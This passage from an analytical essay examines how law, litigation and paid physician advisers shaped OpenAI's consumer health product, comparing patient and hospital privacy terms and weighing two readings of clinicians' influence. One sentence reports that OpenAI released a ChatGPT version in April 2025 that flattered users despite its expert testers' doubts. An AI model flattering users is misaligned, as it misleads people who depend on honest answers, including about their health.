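The law seems to have influenced how companies handled data more than medical opinion did. OpenAI said its November notice provides information required by health data laws in Washington state and Nevada. In January, OpenAI excluded the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom from ChatGPT Health. It gave no reason, but all three have stricter data protection laws than the United States.

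Hospitals get better privacy terms from OpenAI than patients do. OpenAI sells hospitals versions of ChatGPT that support compliance with HIPAA, under a signed business associate agreement that hospitals can enforce. It does not offer that agreement for the consumer product, so patients who share the same records have only a privacy notice, which OpenAI may revise.

Litigation may have prompted the changes of October 2025. Two months earlier, the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, and the company announced new safeguards within days. OpenAI had consulted physicians before the lawsuit, but the lawsuit may have made their advice urgent.

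### Who set the standard and who decided

On one reading of this record, clinicians substantially influenced the products by setting the standard for a good answer. They wrote the criteria, their ratings affected how urgently ChatGPT refers people to a doctor, and the models improved on the tests they designed. If a man with chest pain calls an ambulance because of a physician's criterion, the company's commercial reasons for consulting that physician do not make him worse off.

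The other reading is that companies took the advice that improved their products but made all the larger decisions themselves. OpenAI chose the physicians, the conversation topics, the grader and the score it considered good enough, and decided when to launch and what to do with the data. In April 2025, it had already released a version of ChatGPT that flattered users, despite the doubts of its own expert testers.

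The second reading fits more of the evidence because it explains both the improvements and the reversals. Better answers about chest pain make ChatGPT safer and more attractive, so both OpenAI and its advisers wanted them. Their interests differ on whether to wait for a trial and whether to leave a patient's conversations out of training, and on those questions OpenAI followed its own preference. However, the evidence comes mostly from OpenAI's own publications, and companies seldom announce features that their advisers persuaded them to abandon.

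Journals' conflict-of-interest rules keep many of OpenAI's paid advisers from writing editorials about the company, which makes disagreements between OpenAI and its advisers harder to see. If OpenAI had to publish its advisers' assessment before a launch, as drug companies have to show regulators their trial results, outsiders could see which advice it had rejected.
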